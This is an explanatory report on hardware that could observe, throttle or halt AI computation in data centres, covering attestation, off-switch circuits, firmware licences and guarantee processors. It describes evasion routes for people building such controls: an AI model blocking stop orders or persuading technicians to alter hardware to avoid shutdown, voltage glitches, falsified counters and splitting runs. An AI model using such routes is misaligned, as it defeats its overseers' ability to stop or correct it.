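# Supervisory hardware in AI data centres: where it could sit and who would operate it

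## What a supervisory layer does and what an AI cluster is made of

A supervisory hardware layer is equipment in a data centre that can observe, limit or stop AI computation and that the supervised software cannot switch off. It has its own firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) and its own cryptographic keys. Some researchers have proposed such layers as a way to halt an AI system after its software controls have failed, and others as a way for companies or governments to prove to one another what their machines are doing. Both uses depend on the fact that large AI models run on thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, in buildings that use too much power to hide easily.

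Most complete designs are still proposals, simulations or small prototypes, but many of their components are ordinary data-centre equipment.

### The four functions

A supervisory layer can observe, attest, limit and stop. Observing means collecting data about a computation, such as how much power a chip draws, how much traffic leaves a server and what is in memory. Limiting means slowing the hardware or reducing its connectivity, for instance by capping its power or closing some of its network links.

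Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware or software it runs. Typically the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. At start-up the device computes a short fingerprint of the code it loads and signs that fingerprint with the key. Someone elsewhere then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an extension for AI training in which the hardware keys also certify a temporary key that signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs could then confirm what the machine ran. NVIDIA, the dominant designer of accelerators, already offers attestation commercially across a whole rack of its newest chips. Attestation alone does not prevent a developer from running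 other software and declining to show a signed statement.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani, Malek and colleagues, 2026) argues for being able to slow a chip as well as shut it down, because a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. Shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, but more often the people in charge are unsure what a model is doing, and slowing the chip gives them time to investigate. The paper's evidence comes from a simulated NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, where cutting one memory resource to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80%.

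The functions differ a good deal in maturity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which correspond roughly to observing, attesting, and limiting or stopping. It rates cloud billing records and coarse power metering as deployable now, and counters inside the chip that tally computation for a regulator as still needing research. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

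### What it adds to software safeguards and ordinary management

AI companies mostly restrain their models with software. They filter a model's inputs and outputs, restrict which files and tools it can use, and train it to refuse certain requests. Ma and colleagues object that training and filtering leave the model's capability intact, so a successful bypass gives access to all of it. Access restrictions are stronger, but an AI agent is useful only if it has broad permissions, and it runs on the same software stack as the rules that restrict it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a survey of ways to enforce a halt, lists software monitoring separately from controls in hardware and at the data centre, and warns that software may be easier to subvert.

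Supervision is harder to distinguish from ordinary data-centre management, because administrators already observe, limit and stop machines remotely. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* describes a central control plane that assigns jobs to machines, gathers readings from racks and cooling loops, and applies security policy across the site. This arrangement lacks independence. The company that runs the cluster holds the passwords. The control plane is mainly meant to keep the machines busy, and much of it is ordinary software on ordinary servers. A supervisory layer has to keep working when the software above it, and possibly the company that runs the cluster, cannot be trusted.

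### A cluster from the chip outwards

The accelerator does the arithmetic. It is usually a graphics processor (GPU) or a chip such as Google's TPU. Stacks of fast memory beside it hold the model's parameters and intermediate results. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of this memory and can read it at 22 terabytes a second. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA designs most of the accelerators in use and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, while AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have rival designs. Samsung and SK Hynix are major makers of the memory.

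Accelerators sit in server trays. In NVIDIA's GB300 rack, a recent and typical product, each tray holds four GPUs and two general-purpose processors, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. Those processors run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. Server makers such as Supermicro, Lenovo and GIGABYTE build and sell racks that use NVIDIA's parts.

Each tray also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that powers, monitors and updates the server. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as separate from the operating system and able to work even when the server is shut down. Engineers call this access out-of-band because it uses separate wiring and processors, so it still works if the main system fails or is compromised. Lenovo's *Rack front view* shows two small switches connecting the management controllers in a 72-GPU rack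 to their own network. The controller's privileged access also makes it an attractive target, and the US National Security Agency warns that attackers can use its firmware to control a server remotely while bypassing the usual security tools. A supervisory layer that relies on the controller is exposed to the same attacks.

Network cards connect the tray to everything outside the rack, and NVIDIA's design uses separate cards for two kinds of traffic. East-west traffic runs between machines inside the cluster, and each GPU has its own card for it. North-south traffic runs to storage, management systems and the internet through a DPU, a network card with its own general-purpose processors. In the mode that NVIDIA specifies for the GB300, all network communication to the tray's main processors over this card first passes through software on the DPU. This standard part is therefore already close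 to a supervisory position.

Inside the rack, a much faster set of links called NVLink connects every GPU to every other, so that all 72 can work as one machine. Nine switch trays carry this traffic. NVIDIA rates each GPU at 1,800 gigabytes a second over NVLink, compared with about 100 through its network card. Traffic within a rack never reaches the network card, so a device placed there misses most of the communication between GPUs.

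AMD distinguishes four networks beyond the rack: one for management, one for users, one for storage, and a fast fabric between accelerators. The fabric is often a tree of switches, with each server attached to the lowest layer. Petrie and Aarne describe a separate front-end network, with its own switches, that handles the internet connection and networked storage. The gateway at its outer edge consists of the routers and firewalls through which data enters and leaves the site. NVIDIA sells switches as well as chips, so one company can supply the accelerator, the network card and much of the network.

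According to AMD, a large site takes power from the grid at 230,000 to 500,000 volts, and transformers lower the voltage in stages to about 415 volts at the data hall. Power shelves in each rack convert the power to direct current at around 50 volts and feed a metal bar that runs behind the trays. Other industries supply this equipment. Siemens has published a power and control design for NVIDIA's newest racks with nVent, which provides the cooling, and Fluence, which provides the energy storage. The electronics maker Flex sells power shelves that, according to its *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), report their readings over a standard management interface. AMD recommends battery backup only for switches, storage and the control plane, so a power cut can halt the accelerators while the equipment that manages them keeps running.

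Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Pumps push liquid through metal plates on the hottest chips, and the liquid carries the heat out of the rack. Of the 136 kilowatts that Lenovo budgets for a GB300 rack, liquid removes 118 and air the remaining 18.

### The reference cluster

The reference cluster has 1,000 racks, each with 72 accelerators and drawing about 130 kilowatts. In total, it has 72,000 accelerators and draws about 130 megawatts, not counting the cooling plant and the rest of the building. If each rack has the parts of a GB300 rack, the cluster contains the following.

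| Part | In one rack | In 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 72,000 |
| General-purpose processors | 36 | 36,000 |
| Server trays, each with a management controller | 18 | 18,000 |
| Network cards for east-west traffic | 72 | 72,000 |
| DPUs for north-south traffic | 18 | 18,000 |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 9,000 |
| Out-of-band management switches | 2 | 2,000 |
| Power shelves | 8 | 8,000 |

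Putting a supervisor in every accelerator means paying for and inspecting 72,000 devices, compared with 18,000 for one in every DPU.

The power figure holds for NVIDIA's Blackwell racks. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide puts the GB200 rack at about 120 kilowatts, Supermicro gives 125 to 135 for its version, and NVIDIA gives up to 142 for the GB300. The next generation, Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA describes as in full production, also has 72 GPUs per rack but draws far more power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, so a thousand of these racks could need well over 200 megawatts.

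Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, slightly more than one rack of the reference cluster draws. A run of that size would barely change the reading on the site's main electricity meter.

### Whom the layer has to restrain

Where a supervisory device should go depends mostly on what the party it restrains can reach. Four such parties appear in the literature, and they vary greatly in what they can reach.

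Ma and colleagues assume that an AI model may execute code, rewrite the low-level programs that run on the accelerator and interact with the operating system, but cannot alter the circuits. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) sets out a paper design for supervising such a model. The supervising code runs on separate processor cores with separate memory, and no wires connect that memory to the cores that run the model. Before anyone loads a model, a control terminal uses attestation to check that the machine has this design. Mickens and colleagues worry that a model could persuade a technician to change the hardware, so they also ask for tamper-evident parts and regular human inspection.

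A cloud tenant, meaning a customer who rents machines, may control everything on a server from the operating system upwards but never enters the building. The cloud company can restrain a tenant with equipment it already owns. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, uses its own network cards to separate customers from one another. The tenant's best way to escape such control is to use other providers. Ansari points out that a customer can split its work among several providers, none of which sees all of it.

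None of this works against the company that runs the cluster, because it owns the management network, employs the technicians and can open any tray. Restraining it requires keys held by an outsider and some protection against physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to cheat only if it can avoid detection, and to confine the secret to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers. But the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which they cite, involved dozens of people, so fear of exposure is only a limited restraint.

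A state can do much more. Petrie and Aarne imagine a government that has hundreds of specialists working in secret and plants weaknesses in the supervisory hardware while helping to design it. A state that openly breaks an agreement could put thousands of experts to work disabling the devices on all its chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring of chips. They might power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This check is simple and requires little trust in electronics, but it gives up all the economic value of running the models.

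A supervisory layer that restrains one party may not restrain another. For example, a management controller may restrain a model or a tenant, but it does not restrain the company that controls it.

### On the data path or beside it

A supervisory device can sit on the data path, where data must pass through it to reach the accelerator, or to one side, where it takes measurements. Petrie and Aarne call a device on the path an interlock. It can both block and record data. The people who rely on it do not need to understand or trust the accelerator's internal workings, because they know what went in and out if they can be sure that data has no other route to or from the accelerator.

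An interlock reduces speed by an amount that depends on which data path it sits on. For the H100, an NVIDIA chip from before Blackwell, Petrie and Aarne put traffic at about 3,000 gigabytes a second to memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 towards the wider network. If the interlock also has to encrypt everything that passes, they estimate that this takes roughly 75 operations per byte. The chip performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encrypting NVLink traffic would take 900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵), or about 3% of its computing power. The figure is about 11% for memory and 0.5% for the wider network. This is the main reason a network card looks much more practical as an interlock than anything close to the memory, even though it gives access to less. The load also grows with each generation, since Rubin moves about seven times as much data to memory as the H100 and four times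 as much over NVLink.

A device beside the path avoids most of this. Petrie and Aarne mention a plug-in management controller that already has power readings and that technicians can swap without replacing the server board. An existing prototype of their scheme also works from power measurements. However, an attacker can more easily feed such a device false data. It also cannot block anything itself, so it has to act through another component, such as the power supply.

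### When contact is lost

A supervisory device will eventually lose its connection to the people who command it, so its designers have to decide in advance what happens then. If the hardware keeps running until it receives a stop order, a signed command to halt, an adversary can keep it running by blocking the message. Ma and colleagues expect both AI models and hostile humans to try this. The alternative is a licence, a signed permission that expires, after which the hardware slows or stops by itself, so an adversary gains nothing by blocking messages. Guillotine's design is cautious here too. The machine restarts in an offline state if its supervising software fails an internal check or if the heartbeat signal is lost.

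The drawback of stopping when a device goes silent is the false trip, a shutdown when nothing was wrong. Large clusters break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At the same rate per chip, one job across the reference cluster would stop about 39 times a day even without a supervisor. A silent device is therefore usually just broken, and a layer that halted everything whenever a device went silent would be unusable.

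There are options between the two. Petrie and Aarne suggest detecting tampering by having each accelerator send a frequent signal that all is well and having people investigate any that miss a scheduled signal. Hardware could also run for a set period after losing contact, or slow down before it stops. A longer grace period makes false trips rarer but gives anyone who cuts the connection more time to use the machines.

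## Inside the accelerator chip

The accelerator is the hardest part of a cluster for an attacker to alter. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals that stay within a chip are much harder to tamper with than signals on a circuit board. The factory also makes the supervisory part together with the rest of the chip, so nobody can divert chips to a buyer before it is installed. However, only the chip's designer can put it there, though NVIDIA has already built several of the necessary parts into its chips for other reasons.

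### What the chip already contains

Each GPU has small processors that manage the rest of the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 of them on a GPU, and some run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the server's main processor. This component has full access to the GPU, including the controllers of the memory that holds the model. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider such processors especially promising as guarantee processors, their name for auditable processors that check what an accelerator is doing and can sign statements about it. Using them this way would require new firmware but no new hardware. However, they would be difficult to audit because outsiders cannot easily confirm what the firmware on a proprietary chip does.

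Two features already give that firmware some protection. Secure boot checks at start-up that the manufacturer signed the firmware. Rollback protection compares the firmware's version number with a stored minimum that can only rise, so an owner cannot go back to an older version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) cites NVIDIA's product documentation for both features on the H100. The H100 also has the built-in secret keys that attestation needs.

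All of this is in commercial use, and it works well against ordinary software attacks. Someone with physical access can instead try a voltage glitch. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the power supply exactly when the chip checks the signature, which can make a false signature pass. Designers can defend against this by having the chip repeat the check several times and compare the results.

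The H100 also has performance counters that record arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and to the main processor. Regulators would want these figures because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and they now rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari judges existing counters the cheapest route to metering and also the weakest. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them, which gives an owner a possible way to falsify the count. The counters suit domestic regulation of cloud companies that cooperate.

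### Confidential computing across many accelerators

Confidential computing is a commercial feature that encrypts a customer's code and data while a machine processes them, using keys that the machine's owner does not hold. The hardware also detects tampering with the protected memory and attests to the software it loaded, which makes the feature useful to a supervisory layer. Its usefulness for large training runs, which use thousands of accelerators, depends heavily on how many accelerators one protected workload can span.

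Until recently, NVIDIA's confidential computing could cover one server at most. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA had an early release for a single server with Intel or AMD processors. In April 2026, Ansari still described the feature as unable to handle work spread over several GPUs. However, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on eight B200 GPUs in one server with the NVLink traffic between them encrypted, then repeated the runs without the protection. Both work for the firm Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

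Protection slowed text generation by about 1 to 3% when the serving software was well configured, and by 30 to 40% when it lacked the right adjustments. Training slowed by 10 to 13%, and by 24% in a run that used 8-bit numbers, because faster arithmetic leaves communication as a larger share of each step. The arithmetic ran at full speed, and nearly all of the slowdown in training came from encrypted traffic between GPUs. The training slowdown was well above the roughly 3% that Petrie and Aarne calculated for encrypting NVLink traffic on an H100. Their figure counted only the computing power needed for encryption, but in practice the GPUs also spend time waiting for one another's data.

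The next limit is on traffic between servers. Normally a network card reads and writes GPU memory directly. With confidential computing on, the B200 blocks this, so data for another server has to go through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not time such transfers, but they measured the encrypted link between a GPU and its main processor at about 10 gigabytes a second, a tenth of what a Blackwell GPU's network card can carry. A training job over many servers would run much slower. A new interface standard would bring the network card inside the protected boundary, but the hardware they tested does not yet support it.

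According to NVIDIA, the Grace processors in a GB300 rack, and so in the reference cluster, do not support confidential computing, but their successor, Vera, does. NVIDIA (2026) advertises a protected environment across the whole Vera Rubin rack, with encrypted links between chips, and lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers as adopting its confidential computing. NVIDIA reports that several of them are already running racks of this type. The protected environment has therefore grown from one GPU to 72. Protecting a job across the reference cluster would require a thousand such racks to extend the same protection to one another over the ordinary network.

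Confidential computing can also hinder supervision, because it protects the tenant from the cloud provider, which may be the party meant to supervise the tenant. According to Asad and Grunseid, the provider can no longer read prompts, outputs, model weights or the traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA's tools for tracing what a GPU is executing switch off automatically in this mode so that they cannot leak protected data. Petrie and Aarne add that the mode blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory, which rules out a plug-in supervisor that takes snapshots of the model.

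The provider can still measure power and network traffic from outside the server. It also knows how many machines the tenant rented and for how long, and it can turn them off. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals like these, together with readings from inside the server, to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against tenants who disguise their work.

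It may be better to put the monitor inside the protected environment. The provider would require every tenant to load an agreed monitoring program and would check the signed statement before the job starts. The program could then report, without revealing the model, whether the work complied with the rules. Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were building records of training runs this way. The reliability of those records depends on who has access to the machine. Researchers have repeatedly broken protected environments on ordinary processors, and in 2025 NVIDIA did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

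### Embedded off-switches

None of these features stops a chip whose owner wants to keep using it. The most detailed design for doing so has no working prototype. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small independent circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator. Each would halt a small piece of logic that the chip needs unless the block has recently received permission.

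When the chip powers on, every block starts with a usage allowance of zero. Each block draws a random 128-bit number from a tiny noise-driven circuit and sends it out as a challenge. The chip collects these challenges, and the owner passes them to whoever issues licences. The issuer signs a licence for each challenge with its private key. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory wired permanently into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount. Every operation then lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.

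The random challenge prevents an owner from using a licence twice. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new challenge matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵. Since the blocks hold only a public key, an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to copy. Because the blocks stop by themselves, they also work on a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

The controlled logic can be very simple. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that sends data left or right according to the first bit of its address. If even a few such switches fail, the chip's results are wrong, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them. The usual tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the smallest features of a modern chip, and making thousands of precise edits on each of 10,000 chips would be an enormous job. Petrie's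 design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. It is also meant to stop a state that openly sets out to unlock its chips, but that is harder and the design may not succeed.

Having many blocks helps much less when they all share a weakness. A stolen signing key would unlock every block, and an error in the common circuit design might do the same. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and a mix of block types, some with other forms of encryption and some with none. The chip's designers would also have to ensure that no useful computation can bypass the blocks.

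The blocks take up little room. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors each comes to 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks then need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie gives this as a share of the chip's area, but strictly it is a share of its transistors, and the two are equal only if the blocks pack as densely as everything else. Newer chips make the share smaller still. NVIDIA gives 208 billion transistors for Blackwell and 336 billion for Rubin, so the same blocks would be about 0.2% and 0.1%. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout is probably a bigger problem than the space they occupy, and Petrie concedes that they could complicate the chip's physical design.

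Handling the licences would be a greater burden than adding the circuitry to the chip. At 10,000 blocks per chip, the reference cluster would contain 720 million blocks, and their challenges alone would total about 11.5 gigabytes per round. If each block needed two licences a day, the rate Petrie assumes in one calculation, the authority would have to sign almost 17,000 challenges a second continuously. A large signing service could manage this, but the volume would make it awkward to carry licences to an isolated site by hand, and security staff may object to so much random-looking data leaving the building. Using fewer blocks per chip would reduce the load in proportion.

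A chip's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a technician who restarts a tray needs new licences before its chips will work again. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection, but this helps only chips that stay on. After a site-wide power cut, every chip would need a new licence at once.

### Slowing the memory system

Ma and colleagues at Princeton worked out how a chip could slow AI work by varying amounts, whereas the off-switch can only allow or stop it. They looked at the memory system because changing the arithmetic circuits would cost more and slow every program on the chip.

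A GPU keeps data at several distances from its cores. Each core has a small shared memory, all the cores use a larger on-chip store called the L2 cache, and large, slower memory stacks sit beside the chip. Ma and colleagues chose four controls. The first closes off part of the L2 cache, the second delays each request to the cache, the third limits how often the cache can send data back, and the fourth limits how many sections of a core's shared memory can respond at once. All four adapt mechanisms that processor designers know well.

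The table shows how much performance is lost when each resource is at one-eighth of its normal level, or when the cache's delay is eight times normal. Flip-flops are circuits that store one bit each.

| Control | Loss in prompt processing | Loss in token generation | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Cache latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not shown by this measure |
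| Cache response rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles |

The pattern in the first two rows comes from the way language models work. A model first processes the whole prompt at once by multiplying large tables of numbers, and the cores reuse the same data many times. If the cache is too small to hold that data, the chip has to fetch it repeatedly from the slower memory outside. A longer delay in fetching data makes little difference at this stage, because the cores have plenty of other calculations to do while they wait.

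The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step reads a lot of data and does little arithmetic with it. The cores hardly reuse anything in the cache, so its size barely matters. They have little else to do while waiting for data, so every extra delay adds to the running time.

A supervisor would therefore need more than one control. The right control also depends on how many requests the machine handles together, because generation for a large batch starts to resemble prompt processing. In the simulations, this happened at batch sizes of roughly 500 to 1,000.

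The controls are fast and fairly selective. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds is an error). The cache-size control is the slowest because data already in the closed part stays usable until other data replaces it. Ma and colleagues also ran six ordinary GPU programs, from scientific computing to graphics, which mostly slowed far less than the language model did, although switching off cores slowed nearly everything.

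These results are all simulated, and the A100 is three generations older than Rubin. The figures for complete models are sums over simulated pieces of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, and cover running the models but not training them. Ma and colleagues expect newer chips to behave similarly because they have the same kinds of memory, but the exact percentages would change.

The paper also assumes that something else has detected the danger. A detector on the chip could classify the model's behaviour, but this would need better methods for interpreting models than exist now. Otherwise, a trusted outside authority has to send a signed trigger, which an adversary can block like any stop order. A licence that expires avoids this problem, and its expiry need not halt the chip. Ansari describes an earlier scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts a GPU to 1%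 of its performance.

Throttling is weak as a permanent limit on someone with spare hardware, because even a reliable throttle slows only the chips it acts on. Someone with access to five times as many accelerators could make up for an 80% cut in speed, at least for work that divides easily. In a cluster, the people in charge would have to slow every machine that the suspect workload can reach.

### Licensing through a firmware update

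Both designs need new chips, but Petrie's 2024 proposal adds licences through firmware, so it could work on accelerators that customers already own. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a serial number and a quantity of clock cycles. At start-up, the firmware looks for a licence that has the right signature, contains the chip's identity number and has a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records the serial number and lets the chip run for the licensed number of cycles. The chip then halts until the firmware finds another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days at an A100's clock speed.

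Petrie guessed that a chip company could write a first version of the licensing firmware in three months and a robust one in six, and have it on chips within a year. NVIDIA had already limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021, and licensing should be simpler because the firmware does not have to tell one kind of work from another. There is little sign that a chip company has done this. Two years after Petrie, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that need research.

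Storage is a constraint because the firmware has to record used licences in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. The safest place is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie thinks only tens or hundreds may be free. With 100 fuses and one burnt per licence, a chip that works for five years could use a new licence only every 18 days, so a regulator might have to wait that long to halt it. The alternative is the later design's random challenge, in which the chip requests permission at each start and does not need to store old licences.

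Security is the main reason to prefer new silicon. The firmware design relies on a single check at start-up, which an attacker can bypass with one successful glitch. An attacker might also find a flaw in any firmware version the manufacturer has signed, and could keep exploiting it on chips that have not been updated. The embedded design uses thousands of checks instead of one. Its drawback is that a mistake in a wired circuit lasts for the life of the chip, whereas a manufacturer can correct firmware with another update.

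Owners also have a strong incentive not to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a legal requirement, or a condition of the warranty and of permission to buy more chips, with attestation to show that the owner has complied. The firmware and hardware approaches could share an approval process and licence format. Firmware could come first, as a defence against smugglers and thieves without much technical skill, and stronger hardware could follow.

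### How long new silicon takes to spread

Petrie and Aarne divide the wait for new hardware into two parts. Changing all the leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years. After that, older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. In total:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the least, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the most.

If manufacturers began serious work in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar, older estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for deployment.

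The second part of the estimate comes from data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Up to the end of 2024, the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, new generations quickly came to provide most of the total. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, provided 3% in early 2023, 59% by the second quarter of 2024 and 77% at the end of that year.

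Growth has since been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so the chips in place at the start of the year made up no more than a third of the stock at its end. If every new chip carries the change and the stock grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, older chips fall to about 10% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If the stock triples each year, they reach the same shares after 2.0 and 3.0 years, and the whole estimate becomes 3 to 7 years.

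This gain is modest and may not last. One year of tripling does not establish a trend, and Petrie and Aarne warn that replacement takes longer if growth slows. A new generation also does not account for all sales from its first day, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* shows that the handover can be fast. Blackwell sales began to ramp up in early to mid-2025, and by January 2026 Blackwell had largely displaced the H100 and the closely related H200 in NVIDIA's sales. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the 1 to 4 years of design work, which faster sales do not shorten.

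The old chips will also still exist after their share has fallen. According to the same data, the world's stock in January 2026 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, over 900 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. These chips may become too few to compete at the frontier but still be enough to train a dangerous model, particularly if training methods keep getting more efficient. A firmware update is the only mechanism inside the chip that could add a licence requirement to them.

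## On the server board and the network card

A company that does not design accelerators can build a supervisory device for the server board or network card and fit it to accelerators that customers already own. But the device has to collect its information over connectors and wires that anyone with access to the tray can reach.

The most developed plan for such a device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which grew out of a concept by the researcher David Dalrymple. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), described a "compliance processor" that instructions would have to pass through before an accelerator could load them, and set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) then set out what the system could be used for, and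 Petrie and Aarne worked out how to build it. The complete system is still a proposal, but cloud companies already use network cards in a similar position for their own purposes.

### What the guarantee processor does

The design puts one or more accelerators in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor. This processor can be small and slow compared with the accelerator, which makes it easier to audit. Its designers could publish the processor's whole design without revealing an accelerator maker's trade secrets.

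The processor may read the accelerator's memory, the instructions sent to it, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use. Using several of these at once is safer, because an attacker has to falsify them all consistently. For large jobs, network traffic matters most, because a single accelerator mostly multiplies matrices and only the movement of data between accelerators shows what the whole cluster is doing.

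In the simplest check, people make the judgement. The processor takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores a short fingerprint of each. An auditor later asks the developer for the full snapshots and the code and data that explain how the computation got from one to the next. This exposes the developer's secrets and takes up skilled engineers' time, so Petrie and Aarne prefer checks that the processor can do alone. It could classify workloads by their patterns of power use and communication, but it would sometimes flag permitted work and miss disguised work. Alternatively, developers could use the accelerator only through a restricted software framework in which forbidden workloads are hard to write.

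They would put most of the research effort into a declared compute graph. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as a matrix multiplication or a transfer between machines. These declarations form a record of every step that produced each block of data. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results to confirm that the accelerator did what the software declared, then checks the record against the rules. Developers could also declare a whole job in advance, so that the processor could reject it before it starts. Declaring in advance fails for models whose next step depends on the data, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens to different parts of the network.

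Recomputing results takes a lot of processing power. Ideally, the guarantee processor could repeat the work of one of the 192 cores on a Blackwell chip. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, rates 72 Blackwell GPUs at 360 petaflops (360 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic, so one core does about

360 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (72 × 192) = 26 × 10¹² operations a second.

A network card may not be powerful enough to do these checks. *A Chronological Analysis of the Evolution of SmartNICs* (2025), a survey of programmable network cards, finds that they are generally unsuitable for AI work because of their modest storage and processing power. A slower processor could check a smaller sample, but it would take longer to catch a false declaration.

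The record would also be large. Petrie and Aarne guess that each accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes a second. The reference cluster's 72,000 accelerators would then produce 720 megabytes a second, or 62 terabytes a day. No single device could keep a full copy, so the guarantee processors would have to share the analysis.

After a successful check, the processor signs a certificate, which might state that a training run stayed below a certain limit without revealing the run's exact size. If the processor only verifies, the owner can still run work that breaks the rules but cannot get a certificate for it. The processor can also be designed to block such work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could also block the accelerator if the owner fails to install a firmware update, which might be required perhaps every three months.

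Neither version can determine what a computation is for. A model that looks for vulnerabilities in software may do the same arithmetic whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. The rules can separate acceptable from unacceptable work only where the computations differ.

### Counting operations across many machines

Petrie and Aarne work through one check in detail, which counts the operations used to train a model on many accelerators. Each accelerator starts with empty memory, and its guarantee processor gives the session a new identity number and sets the operation count to zero. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every accelerator that could have contributed to that data and how many operations each had done. The receiver adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, the receiver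 keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate log entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

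Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering the whole reference cluster would be about 2 megabytes. This is negligible for a transfer of several gigabytes, but it would be a burden on short messages unless the devices sent only the changes.

A developer could try to evade a per-run limit by stopping a run, exporting the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require outside data to have an auditor's signature or proof that it is several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or 27 months of waiting. The scheme also depends on an accurate count from each accelerator. If that count comes from the chip's own performance counters, their weaknesses also affect the cluster total.

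### The management module, a spare slot and the network card

A third party could fit a guarantee processor to an existing server in three places. PCIe, which appears in the table, is the standard connection between a server's processors and its add-in devices.

| Position | What it can read | What it can stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management module | Power and other board readings, possibly accelerator memory | The whole tray, through its power and start-up controls | Honest sensors and wiring on the board |
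| Spare PCIe slot | Accelerator memory | Nothing by itself | Every component that relays the memory's contents |
| Network card | Traffic that passes through it, possibly accelerator memory | Traffic to and from the tray | The absence of any other route for data |

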